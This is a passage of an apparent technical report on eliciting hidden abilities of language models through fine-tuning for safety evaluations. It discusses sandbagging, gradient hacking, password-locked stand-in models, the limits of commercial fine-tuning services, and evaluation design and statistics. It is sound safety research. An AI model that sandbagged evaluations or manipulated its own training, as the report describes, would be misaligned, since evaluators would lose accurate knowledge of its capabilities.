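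Sample efficiency is also a problem if the model sandbags very rarely. Holding back on one training task in 1,000 barely raises the average loss, so training only weakly discourages the behaviour, even if that task is the dangerous one.

The most speculative possibility is *gradient hacking*, in which a model influences how training changes its own weights. For example, it might make itself fail badly whenever its goals change, so that any update to those goals would raise the loss. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures and doubts that a model could do this without very advanced knowledge of its own workings.

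*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports that doubt with an indirect argument. Developers who try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning control the whole training process, yet several hundred steps of further fine-tuning can consistently undo one leading method. It should be even harder for a model to resist fine-tuning when it controls only its own outputs and internal activity. The argument assumes that the model is not much more intelligent than the developers, and better methods of protection would weaken it. Nobody has directly tested whether a model can resist fine-tuning in this way.

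### Artificial and natural sandbagging

Much of this success may be due to how fragile the stand-ins are. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that unrelated fine-tuning removed the sandbagging from most earlier stand-ins. A sturdier one kept sandbagging for longer but also stopped with more training. They did not try SFT followed by RL on the sturdier one. If almost any training removes a behaviour, one method's success is weak evidence for that method. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that fine-tuning can erase the behaviour researchers planted to study, creating an illusion of success.

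This concern also applies to the gpt-oss-120b experiment. The model was following instructions in its system prompt to sandbag, so SFT may have worked partly by making it less responsive to that prompt, as fine-tuning did with gpt-oss-20b.

Natural sandbagging could be easier to detect than the trained kind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that its red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models never had to work out when to do it. A natural sandbagger might have to reason about when to underperform, and an evaluator who reads that reasoning might catch it. But the same reasoning could help the model adapt to fine-tuning meant to bring out its abilities.

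Using several very different stand-ins would make the results more convincing. Cedar and Oak both came from Llama 3.3 70B, but Redwood Research's argument about simple rules predicts that training should work however a model came to underperform. Even with varied stand-ins, researchers can only test whether a method restores a level of performance they have already seen, as Redwood Research also points out. They cannot build a stand-in for an ability that nobody has yet brought out.

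## Commercial fine-tuning services and outside evaluators

Cedar, Oak and the sandbagging version of gpt-oss-120b started as open-weight models, so researchers could train them as they liked. The strongest models are mostly closed, and their weights stay on the developer's computers. Outsiders can train a closed model only through a fine-tuning service, where they upload data, the developer runs the training, and they can then send prompts to the tuned model. Developers built these services for businesses that want, for example, consistent formatting. In late 2026 the services cover few recent models, and OpenAI is closing its own.

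### What customers can train

OpenAI began the closure on 7 May 2026, when it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027.

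OpenAI has probably already stopped offering customers fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL). In June 2026, its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, as the only model customers could train this way. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, and by mid-November it no longer listed the model among those awaiting shutdown. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has also offered RL on GPT-5, but only to selected customers.

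Google is still adding models to its fine-tuning services, but late. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026. By then Google had released four models of the next generation, Gemini 4. In August, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed only Gemini 3.5 Flash.

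| Developer | Method | Newest model customers could train | As of | A newer model available in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SFT | GPT-4.1 | November 2026, existing customers only | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI | RL | o4-mini | June 2026, existing customers only | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | SFT | Gemini 3.8 Flash | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Google | RL | Gemini 3.5 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon |

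GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so OpenAI's customers are training a model that is 19 months old. Anthropic and Mistral also started with small models. Mistral opened a fine-tuning service for Mistral 7B and Mistral Small in June 2024, and Amazon's Bedrock service made fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku generally available in November 2024. Both offers may have changed since.

### Hosted training of open-weight models

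Customers get much more control when the model is open. The AI company Thinking Machines launched a service called Tinker in October 2025. The user writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Tinker uses its own hardware to compute how the weights should change, update them, and sample from the model. The user chooses the loss, the reward and the order of the steps, and can download the resulting LoRA.

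Other companies offer services between this and a closed service. Fireworks AI's *Basics* describes hosted RL in which the customer supplies prompts, a scoring program and an agent with access to tools. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains that customers can train every parameter of open models such as Llama 3.1. Google's Gemini service, by contrast, trains only small adapters.

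Tinker's users don't need access to the machines that hold the model, so a developer could in principle offer the same control over a closed model without handing over its weights. Most limits on the commercial services are therefore choices about what to offer rather than technical necessities.

### How the limits affect a measurement

**Settings.** OpenAI lets SFT customers adjust the batch size, the number of epochs and a multiplier on the learning rate. In December 2025, Google Cloud allowed adapter sizes up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only up to 8 for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. If adapter size means the shorter side of the LoRA matrices, a size of 8 gives about 65,500 trainable parameters for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. That is more than enough for an ability that a few hundred bits can bring out, but it may be too little to teach a large body of knowledge. These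 services are therefore better suited to finding latent abilities than to imitating an attacker who has the resources to teach new ones. Google's default quota also guaranteed only one training job at a time, which makes searching over settings slow.

**Undisclosed methods.** OpenAI and Google say their RL uses policy-gradient updates but don't name the algorithm. The missing details can greatly affect how much a model improves. Under the standard result for RL with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, a success rate of 1% rises to 60% if β is 0.2, but only to about 7% if β is 0.5. An evaluator who doesn't know whether there is a penalty, or how strong it is, can't tell whether a small gain reflects the model or the service.

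**Weights and checkpoints.** Without the weights, an evaluator can't steer the model's activations, read facts off its internal state or check what the training changed. Evaluators can get only some of the copies saved during training. For SFT, OpenAI keeps those from the last three epochs, so if a model does best after epoch 4 of a 15-epoch run, the evaluator has to pay for a shorter run to get that copy back. For RL, OpenAI keeps the three copies with the highest average reward on validation problems, which may not be the ones that solve the most problems when given many attempts.

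Google Cloud's SFT doesn't train the model's thinking, and for the Gemini 2.5 models Google suggested turning thinking off or setting it to its lowest level after training. That may suit a company that sorts customer emails, but an evaluator testing hard science questions could end up comparing an original model that reasons with a tuned one that doesn't, and the tuned model might do worse for that reason alone. Google's RL does train the reasoning, and customers can use it after SFT. Ryd and colleagues also used SFT followed by RL to try to counter sandbagging.

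OpenAI's RL service automatically screened every training file before training began. Afterward, OpenAI tested the tuned model in 13 categories, including instructions for illegal acts, and blocked its use if too many answers in any category failed. This is a sensible precaution for a public service, but it blocks the models that a safety evaluator most needs to test. A model trained to stop refusing would probably fail the checks, so the more successful the elicitation, the less likely the evaluator is to be able to measure it.

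An evaluator could train on harmless material instead, such as mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. The tuned model might pass the checks but still refuse the dangerous questions in the test. A score near zero would then reflect refusals, as it did for the released gpt-oss in biology, and the evaluator would have to read the answers to tell refusal from ignorance. An evaluator who keeps to the terms of service could end up with a weaker model than an attacker who disguises hazardous data to get it past the screen.

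OpenAI accepts SFT examples in which the model calls a tool, and its RL graders can reward the content of a tool call, but this is not the same as training the model through a whole agent run. In the forum thread *Tune Gemini 2.5 models by using supervised fine-tuning not working*, a customer reports that Google's service rejected examples with function calls for Gemini 2.5, though it had accepted them for Gemini 2.0.

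Evaluators can work around part of this by running the agent on their own computers, splitting successful trajectories into single turns (as Wei and colleagues did), and uploading the turns as ordinary examples. This fails if the developer hides the model's reasoning, because the examples then contain only the actions.

**Cost.** OpenAI charges for RL by training time and by the tokens used in grading. In a sample log from its guide, a step with about 500 attempts takes 12 minutes, so the full run of 20 steps, or about 10,000 attempts, would take about four hours. At that speed, the 1.4 million attempts that Wang, Yang and colleagues made at one maths problem would take over three weeks. Microsoft pauses an RL job when it has cost $5,000, though the customer can resume it. Testing also costs more, since Google charges 1.5 times the normal price to use tuned models from Gemini 3 onward. A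 commercial customer can afford this for one product, but an evaluator may need dozens of runs for each ability, and the attacker OpenAI imagined had a budget in the millions.

**Withdrawal.** When a developer retires a model, its tuned versions become unavailable too, and nobody can repeat a fine-tuning experiment on it or try a better method. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months, although it normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. A replacement may not be ready in time. Google did not yet offer tuning for any Gemini 3 model when a business asked, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, where to move its tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro before their planned shutdown on 17 June 2026. Google Cloud opened tuning for two Gemini 3 models in preview that summer, both from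 its smaller Flash line.

### Why a failed run is weak evidence

*FineTuneBench* (2024), by Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and James Zou, tested how well commercial fine-tuning services could teach models new facts. The researchers fine-tuned five models from OpenAI and Google on material such as recent news, invented people, revised medical guidelines and changes to programming libraries. The tuned models averaged 37% on questions that required generalising from new information, and 19% when the training was meant to replace existing knowledge. GPT-4o mini learned the most, ahead of the larger GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro learned almost nothing.

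Gemini 1.5 Pro probably did poorly at learning facts about invented people because the service's training was too light or otherwise unsuited to the job, though customers could not see enough of the training to find out. There is little reason to think the model was incapable of learning such a fact, since it could have used the same fact immediately if it had been in the prompt. A smaller OpenAI model also beat a larger one, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on how each service trained its models.

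The benchmark measures how well fine-tuning teaches a model something new, and eliciting an ability that a model already has should be easier. The services have also changed since 2024, and OpenAI is withdrawing the models in the study, so the percentages are a poor guide to tuning Gemini 3.8 Flash today. A failed run is still hard to interpret, because an evaluator usually has no independent way to know whether the model could have learned the task.

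An invented example shows how much this weakens a negative result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. With full control over training, the evaluator would bring the ability out 95% of the time if the model had it, so a failure lowers the chance to about 5%. If a restricted service would bring it out only half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 33%. Running the job again with the same hidden settings might not help much, since it would probably fail for the same reason.

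If a model does well on held-out problems even after light training with poor settings, it can do at least that well. A commercial service can therefore show that a model is capable of a task, but it is a poor way to rule that out.

### What access outside evaluators get

OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources without human help. It found them ineffective, but it could not fine-tune them. OpenAI wrote that the centre would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version before anyone could judge reliably.

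Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should routinely have much deeper access, including the ability to fine-tune. They accept that this creates a risk of leaks and propose three kinds of protection. The first is technical, such as an interface that lets auditors run particular operations on a model without copying its weights. The second is physical, such as a secure site where auditors work on the developer's terms. The third is legal, with duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors, who also see a company's secrets.

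Developers have serious reasons to limit outside evaluators' access to their models. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can't undo the theft. An interface that lets an auditor remove a model's refusals would let an intruder with the auditor's password do the same, and a successful test produces a more dangerous model that someone has to guard. Detailed access can also reveal how a company trains its models. The technical objection is weaker for fine-tuning than for other kinds of deep access, because an auditor can learn most of what matters from the tuned model's answers without seeing its weights.

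That allows a compromise in which the developer runs the evaluator's training job. The evaluator supplies the demonstrations or the scoring program, and the developer switches off the usual screening, trains the model on its own machines and gives the evaluator temporary access to the result. The evaluator keeps the final test, so the developer can't train on it. Google's commercial service can already do part of this by sending the model's attempts to a scoring program written by the customer and receiving only the scores. The program has to run on Google's cloud, but a developer could let an evaluator do the scoring on its own server, which would keep the answers to hazardous questions from the developer.

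OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came fairly close, because METR influenced the training data and SecureBio ran its own tests on the resulting model. SecureBio's work on the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol followed part of this approach with a closed model.

The main weakness is that the developer usually wants a low score. It could run the job once with poor settings and report no improvement, and even an honest team might give up early when a release date is close. The evaluator would need the training logs and a say in the settings. A stronger check is to have the developer run the same procedure on a password-locked copy of the model, which the evaluator knows has a hidden ability. If the training can't recover that ability, its failure to find anything in the real model is very weak evidence that nothing is there. This test would catch a careless run, but passing it would not prove that the procedure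 is good enough, because password locks are unusually easy to undo.

Developer-run training also uses the developer's staff time and computing power when both are scarce. An agreement before the model finishes training would let evaluators prepare their data in advance, which the short gpt-oss review did not allow, and spend more of the available time trying several settings.

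## What the cases share, and how to design a fine-tuning evaluation

The cases ranged from one example to hundreds of thousands. Researchers knew the best score the model could reach, or its ceiling, in only some of them. The table lists a ceiling as known if researchers could measure it separately, for instance by giving a locked model its password.

| Case | Training signal | Amount of data | Ceiling | Outcome |
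|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 base models on MMLU | Answers to multiple-choice questions | About 100,000 questions | Unknown | Newer models' 7-point lead almost disappeared |
| Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA | Medical questions and answers | Over 190,000 questions | Unknown | 85.4%, against 90.2% for GPT-4 with a better prompt |
| Password-locked models, long answers | Worked answers | Often one | Known | Recovered most of the hidden performance |
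| Password-locked models, MMLU | Correct letters | A few hundred | Known | Recovered most of the hidden performance |
| Password-locked models, RL | Right-or-wrong scores | Up to 32,000 attempts | Known | Worked if the model's starting answers were good enough |
| Donoway and colleagues' parameter counts | Task examples | 10 to 100 trained parameters | Estimated by training every parameter | Up to half of the gain from full training |
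| Unlearned facts in Llama 3 8B | Other unlearned facts | 628 questions | Known | Over 88% of the original model's accuracy, for facts from pretraining |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 | Reward for the right answer | One problem, over a million attempts | Unknown | Rose from 36.0% to 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on software repair | Stronger models' successful trajectories | 5,016 trajectories | Unknown | Rose from 6.8% to 40.2% |
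| gpt-oss on professional hacking puzzles | Mainly rewards for finding the flag | 264 puzzles | Unknown | Rose by less than the measurement uncertainty |
| Cedar, a sandbagging model | A stronger model's worked solution | One per benchmark | Partly known | Beat its own password score wherever the team tried |
| Gemini 1.5 through Google's service | New facts | Four kinds of material | Unknown | Learned almost nothing |

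### What explains the differences

Most of the cases that needed little data had a known ceiling. This is partly a selection effect, because researchers can usually measure a ceiling only if the model has already shown the ability. Eliciting an ability that nobody has seen a model use may take far more data than these cases suggest.

A long worked answer teaches a model more than a single label because it corrects the model at hundreds of points, and this affects how an evaluator should use experts' time. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write out a full solution and three minutes to label a multiple-choice question. In sixteen hours, the expert could produce 16 solutions or 320 labels. For the password-locked models, 16 good solutions would have been more than enough, while 320 labels would have been about the minimum.

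More data does not make up for weak demonstrations, because the model learns to copy their mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some locked models with a second password that brought out mediocre answers. When fine-tuned on mediocre demonstrations, these models matched the demonstrator's accuracy faster and more closely than ordinary locked models did. Weak demonstrations may therefore be especially likely to leave a model at a mediocre level if it has already practised mediocre work. Longer training didn't help either. In one case, on MATH, accuracy peaked slightly above its final level, then fell as the model learned to imitate the weak answers.

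RL avoids this problem, provided that the model sometimes succeeds on its own or gets a few demonstrations first.

Most of the apparent disagreements between studies come from differences in the task, the model or its earlier training. The locked models gained little beyond the first four demonstrations because they had practised the whole task thousands of times, whereas the software agents had rarely practised theirs and kept improving over thousands of trajectories. Demonstrations from a stronger model helped those agents but not gpt-oss, which already had a lot of training as an agent. RL on one maths problem improved Qwen far more than Llama, probably because their earlier training differed. An evaluator can't assume that the number of examples used in one of these studies will be enough for another model.

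### Setting up the test

METR's example guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities (2024) call for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and working as an agent. METR describes them as informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on the work of institutes in nine countries and the EU and gives more detail on how to divide the problems. The last two deal mainly with prompts, tools and settings, but most of their advice also applies to fine-tuning.

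Suppose an evaluator has 200 problems written by experts and wants to know whether fine-tuning gets more out of a model than good prompting. The evaluator should first write down a claim specific enough to test, such as that training on at most 64 worked answers raises the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, compared with the best prompt found in the same amount of working time. A claim about attackers would need to assume the attacker's budget and data instead. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to score answers and how large a difference would support the claim.

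The next job is to divide the problems into sets that do not overlap:

| Set | Problems | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 4 | Reading the model's answers by hand and fixing obvious faults |
| Training | 64 | Demonstrations for fine-tuning, or examples for the prompt |
| Validation | 32 | Choosing prompts, settings and checkpoints |
| Test | 100 | The final measurement |

As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the problems for tuning and 20–30% for the test, though it says the absolute number of tuning problems usually matters more. Here that split would leave only 40 to 60 test problems, too few to detect anything but a large gain. Experts need to write full solutions only for the 64 training problems, since the others just need checkable answers.

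Before training, the evaluator should make sure the model roughly matches its developer's published scores on a public benchmark. A wrong chat template or a compressed copy of the model can lower performance for reasons unrelated to the task.

The search for a prompt should use the same training and validation problems as the fine-tuning, and get about as much time. Both versions of the model need the same scoring rules, but their prompts can differ, because each version should have the wording that suits it best.

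The evaluator then fine-tunes the original model separately on 1, 4, 16 and 64 worked answers. If the score on the validation problems jumps after one or four answers and then levels off, the model probably had most of the ability already. If the score is still rising at 64, more data might raise it further, so the result is a lower bound. The same runs provide the losses for calculating EDL.

Data from a second source is useful if the evaluator can get it. Wang and Heckel found that maths scores depended heavily on the source of the demonstrations, but changed by less than one point when they used a different single problem to start RL. They also point out that a benchmark's official training data can be a poor match for the test. For example, MMLU tests general knowledge, but its training data mostly teaches reading comprehension.

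After using the validation problems to choose a checkpoint, the evaluator searches again for a prompt that suits the trained model. The evaluator then runs both versions of the model on the test set, only once, because changing settings after seeing the test results would turn the test set into another validation set.

METR's guidelines allow some repairs at this stage. They divide an agent's failures into three kinds:

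- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that would work on almost any task, such as a refusal, a crash or an instruction that the scaffold cut off.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that might cause trouble on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of time, but one that never checks may miss its mistakes.

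Under these guidelines, evaluators try to fix all three kinds of failure on practice tasks. During the test they correct spurious failures, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success, but not real ones. They can also correct tradeoffs if they decided to beforehand. This is reasonable when the aim is to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, but it gives evaluators a lot of discretion. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that treating real failures as spurious can overestimate a model. Reporting the score both before and after the repairs would show readers how much depends on those judgements.

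### Epochs, learning rate and LoRA size

Small training sets need many epochs. For small sets, Greenblatt and colleagues tried three training lengths, which work out to 64, 128 or 256 epochs with four demonstrations and 4, 8 or 16 epochs with 64 demonstrations. With 256 or more demonstrations, they tried one, two and four epochs. An evaluator can copy this schedule but should use validation problems to choose between the durations.

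The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues used 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for long answers and a tenth of that for MMLU's single-letter answers. They trained every weight with an optimiser called Lion, so these numbers don't carry over to LoRA or to other optimisers. Trying at least three rates, each about three times the last, is safer. If the best one is the highest or lowest tried, the search should continue in that direction.

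For LoRA, the main choices are the rank (the length of the added matrices' shorter side) and which layers to adapt. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tried ranks of 16 and 64, adapting either two matrices in each attention layer or all the linear layers. They trained four small models for five epochs on each of several datasets and found that the last epoch usually gave the best validation accuracy. Rank 16 on all linear layers is a sensible start for elicitation, which needs little capacity. If rank 64 does clearly better, the adapter may have been too small, and the evaluator should try a larger one or train all the weights.

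Their results also show that a standard LoRA run may not reach a model's best score. They tested SafeLoRA, which alters a finished LoRA to preserve the original model's safety training. On GSM8K, it raised the best accuracy from 72.8% to 79.1% for Qwen3 4B and from 76.8% to 81.6% for Qwen3 8B. Ordinary LoRA may have changed the Qwen models too much, though they did not test this explanation. SafeLoRA usually lowered the Llama models' accuracy.

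When the validation set is small, the best score among many settings is likely to be too high. With 32 problems and a true accuracy of 50%, a score has a standard error of nearly 9 points. If eight checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average. In practice, all the checkpoints are tested on the same problems, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. Averaging each setting's score over several training runs before choosing reduces it further. The separate test removes this bias from the final score.

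### How large a gain has to be

If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 test problems and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The difference between two independent scores with that much error has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference has to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. A fine-tuned model that really was 14 points better would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance would push the measured gain below it as often as above it. The true gain would have to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

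Paired scoring can detect smaller gains from the same 100 problems. The evaluator compares the two versions problem by problem and looks at where they disagree. Suppose the results are:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted model right** | 46 | 4 |
| **Prompted model wrong** | 14 | 36 |

The prompted model scores 50% and the fine-tuned one 60%. As independent scores, they would be too close to tell apart. But 82 of the problems gave the same result both times, so the difficulty of those problems cannot explain the difference. Let b be the number that only the fine-tuned model solved and c the number that only the prompted model solved. The standard error of the difference is

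√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is √(18 − 1)/100, or 4.1 points. A gain of 10 points is now more than twice its standard error.

Pairing reduces the standard error only to the extent that the two versions solve and miss the same problems. If the fine-tuned model had solved 30 problems that the prompted model missed, and missed 20 that the prompted model solved, the gain would still be 10 points, but the standard error would be 7 points and the result would again be inconclusive.

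Several attempts at each problem also reduce the error, up to a point. Suppose the model's chance of success is spread evenly across the problems, from 0% to 100%. With 100 problems and one attempt at each, the standard error is 5 points. Ten attempts at each reduce it to 3.2, but no number of attempts can reduce it below 2.9, because a different 100 problems might have been easier or harder. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, propose statistical models that also estimate how difficult each problem is. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, these often gave a more precise estimate of the uncertainty than current methods. For two versions of one model, a paired comparison is much simpler and probably good enough.

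### What can go wrong

An overfitted model has adapted to its training or validation problems in ways that don't help elsewhere. The usual sign is a much higher score on those problems than on the test. METR suggests testing a version that has adapted less closely to those problems, to see whether the extra training lowered the test score. It also recommends comparing scores by difficulty. A model that fails many easy problems may need better elicitation, and one that solves a few very hard ones may be guessing well or may have memorised them. METR advises discarding a problem only if there is specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a published solution, and not just because the model did surprisingly well on it.

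If test problems nearly duplicate training problems, a model can score well without any general ability. Expert problems often come in groups, like the three questions on each protocol in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. Suppose the 200 problems are really 40 scenarios with five questions each. If the evaluator assigns questions at random, about 38 of the scenarios will have questions in both halves, and a model could learn facts in training that answer test questions. Assigning whole scenarios to one half or the other prevents this. Grouping also makes the score less precise. If a model tends to get all five questions in a scenario right or all five wrong, 100 questions carry little more information than 20, and the standard error approaches 11 points. A search for similar wording will catch some remaining duplicates, but someone who knows the subject should also look for problems that ask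 for the same thing in different words.

Training can also damage skills that the test depends on, such as reasoning at length before answering. The evaluator should give both the original and the trained model a short set of unrelated tasks and check whether the trained model still reasons the same way. If its performance has fallen, a lower learning rate or fewer epochs may avoid the damage. Demonstrations should also have the same form as the answers in the test, because a model trained to reply with one letter may keep doing so when a question needs a page-long answer.

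Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this happen after fine-tuning models on ARC, where every answer is a single letter. They asked the models 1,840 questions that invite harmful answers and used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the replies. Qwen3 8B's best ARC score rose from 86% to 91%, but the share of its replies judged unsafe rose from 7% to 36%. For Qwen3 4B, that share rose from 27% to 49%. When the researchers read the replies of one of the 4B models, they found mostly meaningless single characters, many of which Llama Guard had classified as unsafe. An evaluator who looked only at these percentages would have concluded that training had made the models more dangerous, when they had largely lost the ability to answer.

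The study concerns safety judgements, but a grader of dangerous abilities could make the same kind of mistake. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a fine-tuned model's answers, which they did using GPT-2. High perplexity can mean the text is incoherent, but correct and unusual text, such as a chemical formula, could also score high. People should therefore grade a sample of answers and compare their marks with the automatic ones. The sample has to include answers from the fine-tuned model, because a grader that works well on the original model may fail on the new style. Simple grading programs can instead make scores too low. Vishnubhotla and colleagues extracted final answers by matching text patterns, and they note that small differences in format may have lowered some models' scores in this way.

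The last common mistake is to stop at the first run that shows no gain, since SFT can fail even when the model has the ability. For example, Redwood Research points out that training might not converge in deeply recurrent models, which feed their own internal results back through many steps.

When fine-tuning fails, the first clue is usually how the model does on the training problems. If it can't reproduce the demonstrations even after many epochs, the problem is probably the learning rate, the format or the adapter. If it reproduces them perfectly but does no better on validation problems, it may have memorised the demonstrations, and the evaluator should try longer answers, more varied problems or a different source. If it sometimes succeeds over many attempts, RL is worth trying. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which saves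 colleagues from repeating failed approaches. A report of a negative result is most useful if it lists every setting the evaluator tried.

### Two control models

Running the procedure on a model known to have the ability shows whether the procedure can find it. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and checking that the score is reasonable. It also suggests using a password-locked model, whose final score should be the same as if it had never been locked. For the 200 expert problems, the evaluator could take another model that solves many of them when prompted, lock it, and have a colleague who doesn't know the password run the procedure. If no available model can solve the problems, the evaluator will have to use easier ones from the same field.

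The second control is a model known to lack the ability, which shows how much the training data teaches. In biology, this could be one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. In other fields, it might be a small model trained mainly on unrelated text. Suppose fine-tuning raises the tested model's score from 50% to 70% and the control's from 25% to 27%. Then the 64 worked answers contain little that helps a model without the relevant knowledge, so the tested model's gain probably drew on what it had already learned. If the control's score instead rises to 45%, the answers may be teaching the subject, or the test may contain clues that any model can learn to use.

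Both controls have limits. A stronger model may learn new material faster than the control, so a small gain in the control doesn't prove that the tested model learned nothing new. Recovering a locked ability is only a minimum standard, since ordinary locks are easy to undo. METR does not make the locked-model check a firm requirement.
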